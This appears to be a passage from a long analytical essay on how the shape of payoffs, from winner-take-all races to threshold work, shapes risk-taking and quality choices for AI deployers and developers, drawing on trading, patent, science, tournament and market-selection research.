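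A single race is almost entirely winner-take-all, but over thousands of races the second-best firm also does well. The top firm won 21 percent of races, the next won 18 percent and the third won 15 percent. If all races were worth the same, these firms would earn £12.6 million, £10.8 million and £9 million of the £60 million, before costs. A firm that won 3 percent would earn £1.8 million. Six firms won 82 percent of the races, and most races also had a loser from this group, usually beaten by another member. Being fast enough to join the group therefore matters much more than being the best firm in it.

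A dispute at Eurex, a German derivatives exchange, suggests how much a tiny speed advantage might be worth. Global Trading's *Eurex’s frames-to-packet switch amounts to a CST ban, sources say* reports that the French trading firm Mosaic Finance accused competitors of sending the exchange streams of malformed data, which they could use as the start of an order when news arrived. Mosaic's laboratory tests suggested that this saved up to 6.4 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) and quadrupled a firm's chance of being first. Mosaic put the possible cost to other traders at up to €100 million. Eurex disputes Mosaic's account, and a court rejected the case on procedural grounds. Eurex nevertheless extended its message limits to cover such data from April 20, 2026.

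The London measurements are strong evidence, though they are over ten years old. More recent studies have less complete data. *Data-Driven Measures of High-Frequency Trading* (2026) counted an average of 68 opportunities for such races per stock per day across 120 American stocks between 2010 and 2023. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) found that orders at CME, a large American futures exchange, also arrive within microseconds of each other. Races are the leading explanation, but CME's public data don't include the losing orders.

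Speed races also offer little reward for intelligence. Aquilina and colleagues describe the opportunities as so mechanical and obvious that capturing them depends mainly on speed, and firms build their trading rules into hardware to save time. A large language model would be far too slow to take part, though a firm might use one to design the hardware or look for new signals.

### Patent races

The prize in a patent race is a temporary legal monopoly on the invention, which customers pay for through higher prices. Economic models usually assume that the first company to make the invention gets the whole prize. A company that uses AI agents to search for a new drug or circuit design could face the same kind of payoff.

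Real patent races usually leave something for the loser. The US patent office normally keeps an application secret for 18 months, so two companies can apply for the same invention without knowing about each other. Thompson and Kuhn (2017), in *Does Winning a Patent Race lead to more follow-on Innovation?*, looked for pairs of applications where the second was filed while the first was still secret, and an examiner rejected part of the second because the first already covered it. They found that 10 to 11 percent of patents were in such a race.

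Suppose two companies each claim ten features of an invention, four of which are the same. The first to file can get all ten, while the second can still get a narrower patent on its other six. Those six may be valuable, or they may be worthless if the product can't work without the four shared ones. MIT Sloan reports that losers are almost three times as likely as winners to abandon their invention, and that those who continue have to work around the winner's patent.

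Thompson and Kuhn also found that winners did 14 percent more related research afterward. *Beyond the finish line* finds instead that losing leads companies to innovate more, because shareholders put pressure on managers. Both could be right, since a company may give up on one invention and work harder on others. Thompson and Kuhn found no evidence that winning a single race made a company more profitable. Large companies win and lose many races in roughly equal numbers, so their income depends much less on any one of them.

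This is good evidence about who gets the patent but not about how much the winner earns. The method also misses companies that gave up before applying, which may have been left with nothing. In a later presentation of the research, Thompson and Kuhn (2019) show that races were most common in computers and communications and least common in biotechnology. The prizes in biotechnology may still be large, because one drug patent can be worth more than hundreds of software patents.

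### What scientists lose when they are scooped

Scientists also race to publish first, and many fear being scooped. Their reward is mostly credit from other scientists, which helps them get jobs and grants. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) measures how much of this credit the loser keeps.

Hill and Stein studied structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. These scientists have to upload their results to a shared database before publication, and the database hides the results until about the time the paper appears. From these records, Hill and Stein identified 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017 in which two or more teams had independently finished the same structure before any of them published it.

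Scooped papers received 21 percent fewer citations than the winning papers, or 44 percent of the combined total. Scooped projects were only 2.6 percent less likely to be published, but nearly 20 percent less likely to appear in a top-10 journal. Journal placement explained most of the citation loss, since the difference between papers in the same journal was only 4 percent.

Reputation mattered too. A well-known lab that beat a little-known one received 65 percent of their combined citations, but a little-known lab that beat a well-known one received only 46 percent, less than the lab it beat. This resembles Adler's account of stardom, in which audiences prefer performers who are already popular.

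Scientists greatly overestimate the advantage of publishing first. In a survey, they guessed that they had a 27 percent chance of being scooped after submitting a paper, and that they would then get 59 percent fewer citations than the paper that beat them. The actual chance was about 3 percent. Their guesses imply an expected loss of 16 percent of their citations, when the true figure was below 1 percent.

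Such beliefs can affect how people work. Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don’t Want to Get Scooped* reports that scientists in the most competitive races uploaded their results two months faster than those working on less sought-after proteins. Hill and Stein conclude from related research that competition leads scientists to rush and produce worse work. A deployer who wrongly believed that second place was worthless might likewise push an agent to work faster even if quality suffered.

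Scooped scientists lost more than the 21 percent figure suggests, because their later work also received 20 percent fewer citations. Among novices, that drop was 34 percent. The penalty might be smaller in fields where two teams rarely give the same answer, and larger in mathematics, where repeating a proof adds less than repeating an experiment.

### Work that only has to pass

Much routine work involves no rival to beat, and a result that meets a standard earns most of the value. Suppose a retailer receives 10,000 support questions a month and saves $4 in staff time whenever an AI agent resolves one. A model that resolves 80 percent of them saves $32,000 a month, and one that resolves 85 percent saves $34,000. The retailer should therefore pay at most 20 cents more per question for the better model.

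Each problem in this example is worth either its full value or nothing, but the total value rises linearly with the share of problems solved, so the last percentage point is worth as much as any other.

AT&T, the American telephone company, provides one of the better measurements of how much quality is lost by using a cheaper model. It uses routers to send employees' simpler requests to cheaper models. PYMNTS's *AT&T Slashes AI Costs by Adopting Model Routers and Open Source* (2026) reports that this cut the cost of coding and some other advanced tasks by as much as 56 percent, while quality fell by 2 percent. Suppose a task costs $1 on the best model and a 2 percent loss of quality reduces its value by 2 percent. Routing then saves 56 cents, so the best model is the better choice only for tasks worth more than $28.

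The figures come from an AT&T vice president, and 56 percent is a maximum rather than an average. They don't cover customer support, so treating support as threshold work is a judgment. Even so, AT&T is acting on its results and wants open-weight models to handle 60 to 70 percent of employees' requests in the coming years, up from 40 percent.

Other reported savings are larger but harder to interpret. *当AI账单失控，模型路由器成为企业降本新宠*, a Chinese article on routers by 潘, reports that the software company Palantir says its router cut computing costs by 97 percent in one case by replacing GPT-5.1 with the much smaller GPT-5.4 Nano. McCarthy Building, a construction company that uses the same router, processed 60 percent fewer tokens than a year earlier. But the router also rewrites prompts and blocks duplicate requests, so the reduction doesn't show how often a cheap model was good enough. The founder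 of Martian, another router company, warns that routers with high benchmark scores don't always do as well in practice.

In document processing, whether a cheaper model saves money can depend on catching its mistakes. Financiarul's *Cum pot companiile reduce factura AI cu până la 99%* estimates that processing 1,000 invoices would cost about $30 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and about 30 cents with its small model, Haiku 5.5. If Haiku fails on 300 invoices and the more capable Opus 5.5 redoes them, the total is $3.90. These figures are illustrative rather than measured, and they assume that the company notices every failure. If the cheaper method lets through one more mistake than Fable would, and that mistake costs $30 to correct, using Fable for everything would have cost less.

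In compliance work, the law sets the threshold. A bank that has made all the required checks earns nothing extra for making them elegantly. *Don't follow the herd on AI cost optimization* (Canning, 2026), an opinion piece by a technology executive, includes compliance checks among the repeatable work that doesn't need a top model, but gives no measurements. Reliability can still be very valuable. If a violation would bring a $10 million fine, cutting the chance of one from 1 percent to 0.1 percent is worth $90,000 on average.

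Many companies have decided they were buying more AI than they needed. Business Standard's *Enterprises face a reckoning in their AI costs* reports that Microsoft reduced employees' spending on tokens in August 2026 and that Apple was lowering its daily limit per employee from $300 to $200. A Google Cloud executive told the newspaper that most Google Cloud customers don't need Gemini Pro because the cheaper Gemini Flash is so capable. Spending limits are weak evidence that good-enough AI is all these companies need, though, because a company may impose them even when a better model would be worth the money.

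Companies also differ in what they need. According to Hindustan Times, Retool's chief executive says it looks for the cheapest models because they increase its revenue, while a founder of the video game startup ReadyM says his company often needs the most advanced ones. Needs can also vary within a single job. Mane (2026), in *How to cut the cost of running AI agents*, recommends choosing a model for each step and saving frontier models for the steps that require judgment.

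### When every rival has the same tool

A better tool helps a company in a race only if its rivals don't have it too. Suppose two equally fast trading firms split prizes worth $100 a day. Either firm can pay $20 a day for a tool that lets it win every race against a rival without the tool. The table shows one firm's daily profit.

| | Rival does not buy | Rival buys |
|---|---|---|
| Firm does not buy | $50 | $0 |
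| Firm buys | $80 | $30 |

Each firm does better by buying the tool, whatever the other does. Both therefore buy it, and each earns $30 instead of $50. Both are now faster, but neither has overtaken the other. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes the speed race in trading as this kind of prisoner's dilemma.

Trading data fit the example well. *The Need for (Trading) Speed* (Romero, 2015) summarizes a study by Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim of two securities that track the same American stock index. Between 2005 and 2011, the median time a trader had to exploit a price difference between them fell from 97 to 7 milliseconds, while the profit available from each opportunity stayed the same. In 2010, a new $300 million cable cut the transmission time between Chicago and New York from 16 to 13 milliseconds, but within a few years firms had moved on to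 microwave towers and lasers.

The seller of the tool may gain the most. In the example, the seller could charge each firm almost $50 a day, because a firm without the tool would earn nothing. An AI developer could therefore collect most of the prize in its customers' market, as long as no other developer offered an equally good tool.

In threshold work, by contrast, a shared tool can benefit everyone. If the same AI support agent saves two competing retailers $32,000 a month each, neither gains an advantage over the other, but both have lower costs and may pass some of the savings on to customers.

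A shared tool can also narrow the gap between rivals. Suppose two design firms produce work of quality 60 and 80, and the same AI agent takes over half of each firm's work, which it does at quality 90. Their average quality rises to 75 and 85, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 10 and the better firm stays ahead. The weaker firm overtakes it only if it benefits sufficiently more from the agent, for example because it gives better instructions.

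### Markets by the shape of the payoff

The following table classifies the main uses of AI. "Judgment" marks a classification that relies on reasoning rather than a measured payoff.

| Market | Payoff shape | Source of convexity | What the second-best gets | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed races in trading | Winner-take-all in each race, but shared among a few firms over a year | The exchange handles orders one at a time | Nothing in that race, but almost as many wins over time | Strong for London in 2015: Aquilina and colleagues |
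| Patent races | Steep, but the loser often keeps something | The law gives disputed claims to the first to file | Often a narrower patent | Good on who gets the patent: Thompson and Kuhn. Judgment on its value |
| Scientific priority | Moderate advantage for the winner | Journals prefer new results | 44 percent of the citations | Strong for structural biology: Hill and Stein. Judgment for other fields |
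| AI Cyber Challenge | Prizes rise with rank | The organizer sets the prizes | $3 million, compared with $4 million for the winner | Strong, but only one contest |
| Products that AI assistants recommend | Steep near the top score, then flat | Each buyer gets one recommendation | Little if assistants agree, much more if they don't | Experiments. Judgment for actual sales |
| Long tasks that one error can ruin | Convex in accuracy until success is likely | The chances of getting each step right multiply | Full value for each finished task | Tests on simple tasks. Judgment for real work |
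| Routine coding and office work | Diminishing returns | None | Nearly the full value | Moderate, from AT&T's own figures: PYMNTS |
| Document processing | Step for each document, linear in total | None, unless mistakes are very costly | Full value for each correct document | Judgment, with an illustrative calculation: Financiarul |
| Customer support | Step for each question, linear in total | None | Full value for each solved problem | Judgment |
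| Compliance | Step at the legal standard | None above the standard | Full value if it passes | Judgment, shared by Canning |

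## Why winner-take-all prizes reward risk

A contestant who wants first prize can raise the average quality of their work or make its quality less predictable. If second place earns little, the less predictable approach may be better, even when it lowers the average.

### How the prize gap sets effort

Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, modeled tournaments, in which prizes depend on rank rather than absolute output. They wanted to explain why a vice president's salary may triple on the day of a promotion to president, even though the person's skills do not. They argued that the president's salary is a prize that motivates everyone who might one day compete for the job.

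In the model, each of two workers chooses an average output *μ*, which costs *C*(*μ*) in effort. Luck then adds or subtracts a random amount. The worker with the higher output gets *W*₁ and the other gets *W*₂. Each worker raises *μ* until a little more effort costs as much as it adds to the expected prize. For two equal workers, this happens where:

*C*′(*μ*) = (*W*₁ − *W*₂)*g*(0)

Here *g*(0) measures how often the two workers' luck is close enough that slightly more output would change the winner. If each worker's luck follows a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*, *g*(0) is about 0.28/*σ*.

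Suppose *C*(*μ*) = *μ*²/2 and *σ* = 1. With a prize gap of 2, each worker produces 0.56 on average, and doubling the gap to 4 doubles average output to 1.13. Adding the same amount to both prizes may attract more contestants but doesn't make them work harder. If *σ* rises to 2, average output at a gap of 4 drops to 0.56 because more of the contests are decided by luck.

Both workers try equally hard, so each wins half the time. Lazear and Rosen show that if workers are indifferent to risk, the right gap between the prizes produces the same effort as paying them for their output. Tournaments are therefore useful when it is easier for an employer to see who did best than to measure what each person produced. But workers in this model cannot choose *σ*.

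### When contestants choose their own risk

Suppose a contestant wins only with a score above 2. The table compares three approaches with normally distributed scores.

| Average score | Standard deviation | Chance of a score above 2 | Chance of a score below −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 0 | 2 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| −0.5 | 2 | 10.6% | 22.7% |

The third approach produces worse work on average than the first, but wins more than four times as often. Its average could fall almost to −2 and it would still win more often than the first. Scores of 1 and −3 both earn the contestant nothing, so the approach's additional bad results don't offset the prizes won by its additional good ones.

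Risk hurts a contestant who is already likely to win. If winning required a score above −1, a contestant whose scores average 0 would win 84 percent of the time with a standard deviation of 1, but only 69 percent with a standard deviation of 2. *Strategic Choice of Variability in Multiround Contests and Contests with Handicaps* gives the same general rule: contestants should maximize variability in a weak position and minimize it in a strong one, though an intermediate level is sometimes best.

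Hvide (2002), in *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking*, let the contestants in Lazear and Rosen's model choose their risk as well as their effort. Both take excessive risks and make little effort, even though neither starts out behind. *Risk Taking and Effort Provision in Tournaments with Overconfident Players* (2025) explains that more risk makes differences in effort matter less, so both contestants can make less effort. In the example with a gap of 4, doubling *σ* cuts each worker's cost of effort from 0.64 to 0.16. Each still wins half the time, so both are better off, while the employer pays the same prizes for half the output.

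Overconfidence can weaken this effect. If both contestants believe they are the favorite, each may prefer less risk to protect an imaginary advantage.

### Leaders and followers

Many contests last long enough for contestants to see who is ahead. Cabral and Anderson (2004), in *Go for Broke or Play It Safe*, modeled two patient players who can change how variable their progress is, but not its average. Each plays safe when far enough ahead and gambles when far enough behind. Under some conditions, both also gamble when they are close, so one of them soon pulls away. Cabral (2003), in *R&D Competition When Firms Choose Variance*, found conditions under which the leading company chooses a safe technology and the company behind it chooses a risky one.

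A follower may choose a worse line of research because the leader is not pursuing it. *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000) gives the example of two laboratories looking for a better superconductor, where a material either works for both or for neither. Suppose one laboratory is a step behind with one round left. Material A has a 60 percent chance of working and material B a 50 percent chance. If both laboratories try the same material, the follower cannot catch up. If the leader tries A and the follower tries B, the follower draws level when A fails and B works, which has a 20 percent chance (0.4 × 0.5).

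The leader would like to copy the follower, so both have to be unpredictable. In this example, the leader tries the better material 60 percent of the time and the follower only 40 percent, so the gap tends to grow. Cabral finds that if one path is much better, both players take it. He also suspects that races with more than two players are more complicated.

*Hail Mary Pass* (2023) models a contest in which either player may quit and a risky move can change a player's average progress as well as its variability. A follower who is not far behind stays in the contest and gambles in the hope of catching up.

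With several rivals, even the leader may need to gamble. *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* (Chen, Hughson and Stoughton, 2024) presents a two-stage model in which everyone starts with the maximum risk and only the leader may reduce it in the second stage. The leader should always reduce risk against one rival, but against more than one only if the lead is large enough. The next table illustrates this with rivals who are tied for second place and each take a risk with a standard deviation of 1.

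| Rivals | Leader's advantage | Chance of winning if the leader takes no risk | Chance of winning if the leader takes the same risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 69% | 64% |
| 9 | 0.5 | 4% | 20% |
| 9 | 2 | 81% | 67% |

If nine rivals gamble, at least one will probably get lucky and pass a leader who is only slightly ahead. So the growing number of developers near the top of LM Arena may give even the leader a reason to gamble, to the extent that these developers are competing for first place.

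### Evidence from fund managers

Researchers can test these models on mutual funds, because they can measure how much risk a fund takes from its returns. Most funds earn a percentage of the money they manage. Investors put new money mainly into the best performers and withdraw little from poor ones, so the payoff is roughly convex. Many managers also receive a bonus based on rank. In an example from strategy+business' *Compensation Structures in the Mutual Fund Industry*, the bonus is 100 percent of salary for the top quarter of managers, 50 percent for the next quarter and nothing for the rest. A manager in the bottom half near the end of the year has little to lose by taking more risk.

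Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996), in *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, studied 334 growth-oriented funds from 1976 to 1991. Funds that were losing at midyear increased their volatility more afterward than funds that were winning. Chevalier and Ellison (1995; journal version 1997), in *Risk Taking by Mutual Funds as a Response to Incentives*, estimated how new investment in a fund depended on its performance between 1982 and 1992. Comparing each fund's stock holdings in September and December, they found that funds changed their risk in the direction expected from the incentives this relationship created.

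Later researchers questioned whether losing funds take more risk. Busse (2001), in *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments*, found that the effect disappeared with daily data, and that monthly data had given biased estimates of volatility. Schwarz (2012), in *Mutual Fund Tournaments*, identified another bias. Sorting funds by their midyear performance also partly sorts them by the risk they took, and unusual levels of risk tend to return to normal even if managers don't deliberately change them. After correcting for this, Schwarz still found that underperforming managers increased their risk.

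In daily data from 1999 to 2022, Chen and colleagues found that funds leading at the end of June cut their annualized volatility by 0.421 percent relative to funds in the middle, and funds with larger leads cut it more. But trailing funds also cut theirs, by 0.337 percent. Chen and colleagues suggest that their managers feared losing their jobs, a concern the model leaves out.

Changes in the payoff may explain part of the disagreement. *Changes in Mutual Fund Flows and Managerial Incentives* reports that before 2000, but not afterward, low performers took more risk toward the end of the year. It also finds that managers shifted risk less when the relationship between performance and new investment became less convex. This supports the theory, though other changes in the industry could have had the same effect.

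The evidence that leaders protect their position is stronger than the evidence that followers gamble. Investors may also earn less when funds change their risk. Huang, Sialm and Zhang (2009), in *Risk Shifting and Mutual Fund Performance*, found that funds that increased their risk performed worse than funds with stable risk.

### Publishing the best of many variants

A contestant has less to lose from gambling if it can make several attempts and hide the failures. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Chatbot Arena, now called LM Arena, let a small group of preferred developers test several models privately and publish only the score of the version they chose. Meta, Google and Amazon were among the main beneficiaries.

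If a developer tests several variants whose scores are normally distributed around the same average, the expected score of the best one rises with the number of variants.

| Variants tested | Expected lead of the best over the average | Lead in points if *σ* = 65 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56*σ* | 37 |
| 5 | 1.16*σ* | 76 |
| 10 | 1.54*σ* | 100 |
| 100 | 2.51*σ* | 163 |

In a simulation, *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that testing ten variants raised the highest score by about 100 points, which matches the table if *σ* is about 65. The lead is also proportional to *σ*. If a developer testing ten variants raised *σ* from 65 to 80 by making the variants more different from one another, the expected best score would rise by 23 points, so the change would be worthwhile even if it made the average variant 20 points worse.

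Testing many variants helps a developer find a better model if the variants differ in quality. But experiments on the site showed that submitting several variants could improve a developer's ranking even when the models were identical. That part of the gain is measurement error, and it should disappear once the chosen model collects enough new votes.

LM Arena replied that it invites all developers to submit more models, and that a developer who submits fewer is not at an unfair disadvantage. This addresses the complaint about access, but if every developer tested ten variants and published the best score, all the published scores would still be too high.

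### Training models for their best attempt

Developers usually train models by reinforcement learning, which makes attempts that earn a high reward more likely. The standard goal is to maximize the average reward, but someone looking for a new algorithm needs only one good result. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) argues that the standard goal penalizes variance, so the best result stops improving too soon while the average keeps improving.

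Several methods therefore train a model for the best of *k* attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success, called pass@*k*, is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With 10 attempts (*k* = 10), raising the success rate per attempt from 0 to 5 percent adds 40 percentage points to the chance that at least one succeeds, while raising it from 50 to 55 percent adds less than 0.1. Training for pass@*k* therefore concentrates on problems the model rarely solves. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) found that this restarted learning on hard problems where ordinary training had stalled. Reducing *k* during training often gave strong results on single attempts too, so this approach need not sacrifice reliability.

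A related objective, max@*k*, is the expected value of the highest of *k* scores. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) uses it to prepare models for users who generate many answers and keep the best. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) traces the idea to earlier work on reinforcement learning in simulators. Risk-seeking policy gradients instead maximize the average reward of the top few percent of attempts.

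Suppose one model always scores 5, while another scores 3 on 90 percent of attempts and 10 on the rest. The erratic model averages 3.7. But if a user keeps only the best attempt, its expected score is 5.4 with four attempts and 7.6 with ten, both higher than the reliable model's 5.

Some researchers let a model continue training on the very problem it is trying to solve. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) does this with an objective that gives extra weight to high rewards:

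*J*_*β* = log E[exp(*βR*)]

Here *R* is the reward, and a higher *β* puts more weight on the best attempts. Dividing *J*_*β* by *β* gives the guaranteed reward that would score the same under the objective. For the erratic model above, this is 4.0 at *β* = 0.1, 5.9 at *β* = 0.5 and 7.7 at *β* = 1. It approaches the average of 3.7 as *β* approaches 0, and the maximum of 10 as *β* grows.

The exponential function is convex, so by Jensen's inequality this objective favors a gamble over a guaranteed result with the same average. The developer has therefore built a convex payoff into the training, whether or not the market's payoff is convex. The method in *Learning to Discover at Test Time* also chooses which earlier solutions to develop further based on the best result each has led to, rather than the average.

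Even for discovery, favoring high rewards too strongly can backfire. *CURIO* (2026) warns that a high *β* may reduce exploration of promising ideas that score badly at first, and adds a reward for curiosity. These methods suit work where software can check each attempt and easily discard the bad ones, but an agent that places trades or sends emails cannot discard its failures this way.

### Losses and pay for consistency

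Risk becomes less attractive when contestants are penalized for bad results. In the threshold example, suppose the prize is 100 and a score below −2 brings a penalty. The risky approach with an average of −0.5 raises the chance of the prize by 8.3 percentage points over the safe approach, but raises the chance of the penalty by 20.4 points. The safe approach is better if the penalty is more than about 41.

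Penalties for losing discourage risk-taking only when they fall on the person who chooses the risk. A company that will go bankrupt after any large loss has little reason to care how large the loss is. An owner who expects to keep making bets has more to protect, because losing everything rules out later gains. Lazear and Rosen note that workers who dislike risk tend to be too cautious, which works against the incentive to gamble.

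Rewarding consistency reduces risk more directly. Hvide shows that a tournament can produce low risk and high effort if it gives the highest prize for the "most moderate" output, and suggests that this may help explain workplace norms that seem to promote mediocrity. Most deployers don't need such an unusual contest. For example, a retailer whose savings rise in proportion to the number of support questions resolved gains nothing from an agent that is more erratic but no better on average.

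### Trading safety for speed

A contestant may take risks even when it would bear the losses. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first AI in which a disaster would harm every team, including the winner. A team may still cut back on safety if it considers losing the race almost as bad as a disaster.

Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values winning safely at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams.

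Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the most capable is ahead of the second by Δ. If the first team chooses safety *s*, the second can win only by choosing slightly less than *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to the second team, while letting the first team win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). It will therefore not undercut the first team as long as:

*s* ≤ Δ/*e*

With a lead of 0.2 and *e* = 1, the first team can maintain a safety level of only 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80 percent. That chance falls to 60 percent when *e* = 0.5, and the team can be completely safe when *e* is 0.2 or less. A larger lead also allows more safety, as in Cabral and Anderson's model, where the leader plays safe when far enough ahead.

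Armstrong and colleagues find that extra teams can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. More surprisingly, they find that information about the teams' capabilities can also increase it. One reason may be that, under the formula, teams that discover they are almost level have the most to gain from cutting safety.

*AI race* points out that the model applies to any technology where the first team gets a disproportionate share of the benefits and teams can speed up by relaxing precautions. The current market for AI models fits the first condition poorly, since leads have been short and two developers receive most of companies' spending on models. A system that gave its developer a lasting advantage would fit better. The second condition may also hold only partly, because customers who need dependable agents may reward some kinds of safety work.

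The value of *e* can also represent what a team loses commercially by coming second. If the runner-up earns almost as much as the winner, *e* is small, and a narrow lead is enough for the first team to be safe (a lead of 0.05 when *e* = 0.05, for example). The danger in this model therefore depends heavily on developers believing that second place is worth very little.

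## Whether competition eliminates firms and agents that do not maximize

Competition may leave only companies that maximize profit, even if they never worked out how to do so, because the others go out of business. Economists call this claim market selection. If it is right, deployers whose agents settle for good enough results could disappear without anyone intending it.

### Survival without intention

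Under uncertainty, a company chooses between ranges of possible profits, and one plan may have a higher average but a wider spread than another. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, thought it was nonsense to ask which of two such plans maximizes profit. He therefore looked at results instead of motives. Companies that make a profit survive and those that lose money disappear, whatever their reasons for acting as they did.

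He gave the example of thousands of travelers who leave Chicago on roads they pick at random. Only one road has gas stations. An economist who knows this can predict which road will still have traffic later, although none of the travelers planned the trip.

Alchian argued that firms survive by making some profit, which means doing better than their actual competitors, so the survivors need not maximize profit. Suppose four companies can make a product for $7, $8, $9 and $11, and it sells for $10. The $11 company fails and the other three survive. If the $7 company then expands until the price falls to $8.50, the $9 company fails too. Competition raises the standard only toward what the best existing company can do, so a method that would cut the cost to $5 makes no difference if nobody has tried it.

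Milton Friedman went further in 1953, arguing that a company will prosper and expand if its behavior happens to maximize its returns, and lose resources if it does not, whether it acts from habit or by chance. He concluded that economists can treat companies as if they maximized, just as they could predict an expert billiard player's shots by assuming that he knows the physics. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, also quote Stephen Enke, who argued in 1951 that intense competition eventually leaves only companies that are close to the best possible position. According to *One analogy can hide another* (2009), both sides of the later debate value Alchian's paper, evolutionary economists for reviving their approach and mainstream economists as a defense of maximization.

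### Winter's objections

From 1964 onward, the economist Sidney Winter argued that this reasoning did not explain inheritance, meaning how a successful choice persists and spreads. A company that makes the right choice by chance this year may make a different one next year, so its extra profit does not help the right choice spread. If the company does not know what it did right, its competitors cannot learn from it either.

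Alchian argued that companies imitate whatever successful companies seem to have in common, such as a standard markup, and sometimes innovate by accident when they copy imperfectly. But they may copy the wrong thing, especially if the success was luck. He borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which a million pairs of Parisians toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops once both players have won the same number of tosses. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A company may likewise have survived for a century by luck, in which case copying it might not help other companies.

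Selection is also limited to behavior that some company has tried, and the companies it favors may no longer suit the market after it changes. In Alchian's example, if the gas stations moved to another road, the travelers on that road would be the ones who kept going. He doubted that companies could find the best policy by trial and error in a changing environment, because they could not compare a policy's results with what another would have earned. Winter added that there is little selection where competition is weak.

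Richard Nelson and Winter built a model in which Friedman's conclusion holds. In the model, prices are fixed, every company has access to the same technology, and companies grow by reinvesting their profits, so the maximizers grow fastest and eventually dominate. Blume and Easley showed in 2002 that the conclusion can fail when prices are allowed to change. Which companies are most profitable then depends on which ones have capital, so the market may never stabilize, and inefficient companies can drive out efficient ones.

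### A bet that favors the bettor

Even where selection works well, it may eliminate people who maximize their expected wealth. Suppose a bettor can make the same even-money bet again and again, and wins 60 percent of the time. Each round, the bettor stakes a fixed share *f* of current wealth. A win multiplies wealth by 1 + *f* and a loss multiplies it by 1 − *f*, so the average logarithmic growth per round is:

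*g*(*f*) = 0.6 ln(1 + *f*) + 0.4 ln(1 − *f*)

The table shows what happens to $100 over 100 rounds.

| Share staked | Logarithmic growth per round | Expected wealth | Median wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5% | $724 | $450 |
| 20% | 2.0% | $5,050 | $749 |
| 50% | −3.4% | $1.4 million | $3.34 |
| 100% | Total loss | $8.3 billion | $0 |

Each extra dollar staked earns 20 cents on average, so staking everything maximizes expected wealth. But a bettor who does this goes broke at the first loss. The expected wealth of $8.3 billion comes from a tiny chance of an enormous fortune, and the bettor will almost certainly end up with nothing.

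Wealth grows fastest when the bettor stakes 20 percent of it on each bet, which is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing. This is the Kelly rule for an even-money bet. A bettor who follows it is still a maximizer, but of the expected logarithm of wealth. The example therefore shows that selection can work against agents that maximize the wrong objective, but it doesn't show that selection favors satisficing. A more cautious bettor who stakes 10 percent falls behind but still gets richer, at three quarters of the best growth rate.

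Expected wealth is a better guide when someone can spread money over many independent bets in each round. If a $1 bet returns $1.20 on average, a thousand separate $1 bets return about $1,200 almost every time. A company that runs a thousand AI agents may be in this position if their failures are independent, but agents that are copies of one model may all make the same mistake at once.

### Selection among investors

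In a financial market, the odds depend on what other people buy, a case Blume and Easley analyzed in 1992. Suppose a new product has a 60 percent chance of success, and traders divide their wealth between an asset that pays if it succeeds and one that pays if it fails. The holders of the winning asset share all the money. Trader A puts 60 percent in the first asset and 40 percent in the second, while Trader B is too optimistic and splits 80/20.

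When the product succeeds, A's wealth relative to B's is multiplied by 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. When it fails, A's relative wealth is multiplied by 0.4/0.2, or 2. Over repeated rounds with new products, the average logarithmic growth of A's wealth relative to B's is 0.6 ln 0.75 + 0.4 ln 2, or about 10.5 percent per round, so A eventually holds almost all of their combined wealth.

Even with accurate beliefs, A can lose to B by saving too little. If A keeps 80 percent of its wealth after each round and B keeps 95 percent, A's wealth relative to B's shrinks by about 6.7 percent per round in logarithmic terms, and B eventually holds almost all the wealth. Blume and Easley also found that traders who follow a rational rule can lose out to traders who follow an irrational one if the rational rule does not maximize growth.

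Alvaro Sandroni in 2000, and Blume and Easley in 2006, studied traders who choose both their savings and their investments to maximize their own expected utility. Friedman's intuition is correct if the traders are equally patient and markets are complete, meaning that people can trade a claim on every possible future event. If some traders have accurate beliefs, only those traders survive, whatever their attitudes to risk. A trader who is sure that 80 percent of products succeed considers a long-run rate of 60 percent practically impossible, and sells the claims that pay in that case. When the rate turns out to be 60 percent, this trader has almost nothing left.

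Real markets are incomplete, so the result can fail. Optimists may push up the price of an asset so far that accurate traders prefer to spend more now and save less. This choice is best for them, but it gradually shrinks their share of the wealth.

These are strong results about beliefs and saving, but they give little support to the idea that selection removes satisficers, because everyone in the 2000 and 2006 models is a maximizer, including the traders who disappear.

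### Profitable companies that fail

In 1999, Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner found a direct conflict between profit and survival. In their model, companies decide how much of their earnings to keep and how much to pay their owners. A company that maximizes the expected present value of these payments never keeps more than a certain reserve, so a long enough run of losses will ruin it.

Suppose a company gains $1 million a year with probability 60 percent and otherwise loses $1 million, and fails when its reserve is gone. If it pays out everything above $3 million, it will eventually fail, because three losing years in a row are always enough to use up its reserve. If it starts with $3 million and keeps everything, its chance of ever failing is (0.4/0.6)³, or about 30 percent, but its owners never receive a dollar. The company that failed may have served its owners far better, so survival is not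 always a sign that a company did what its owners wanted.

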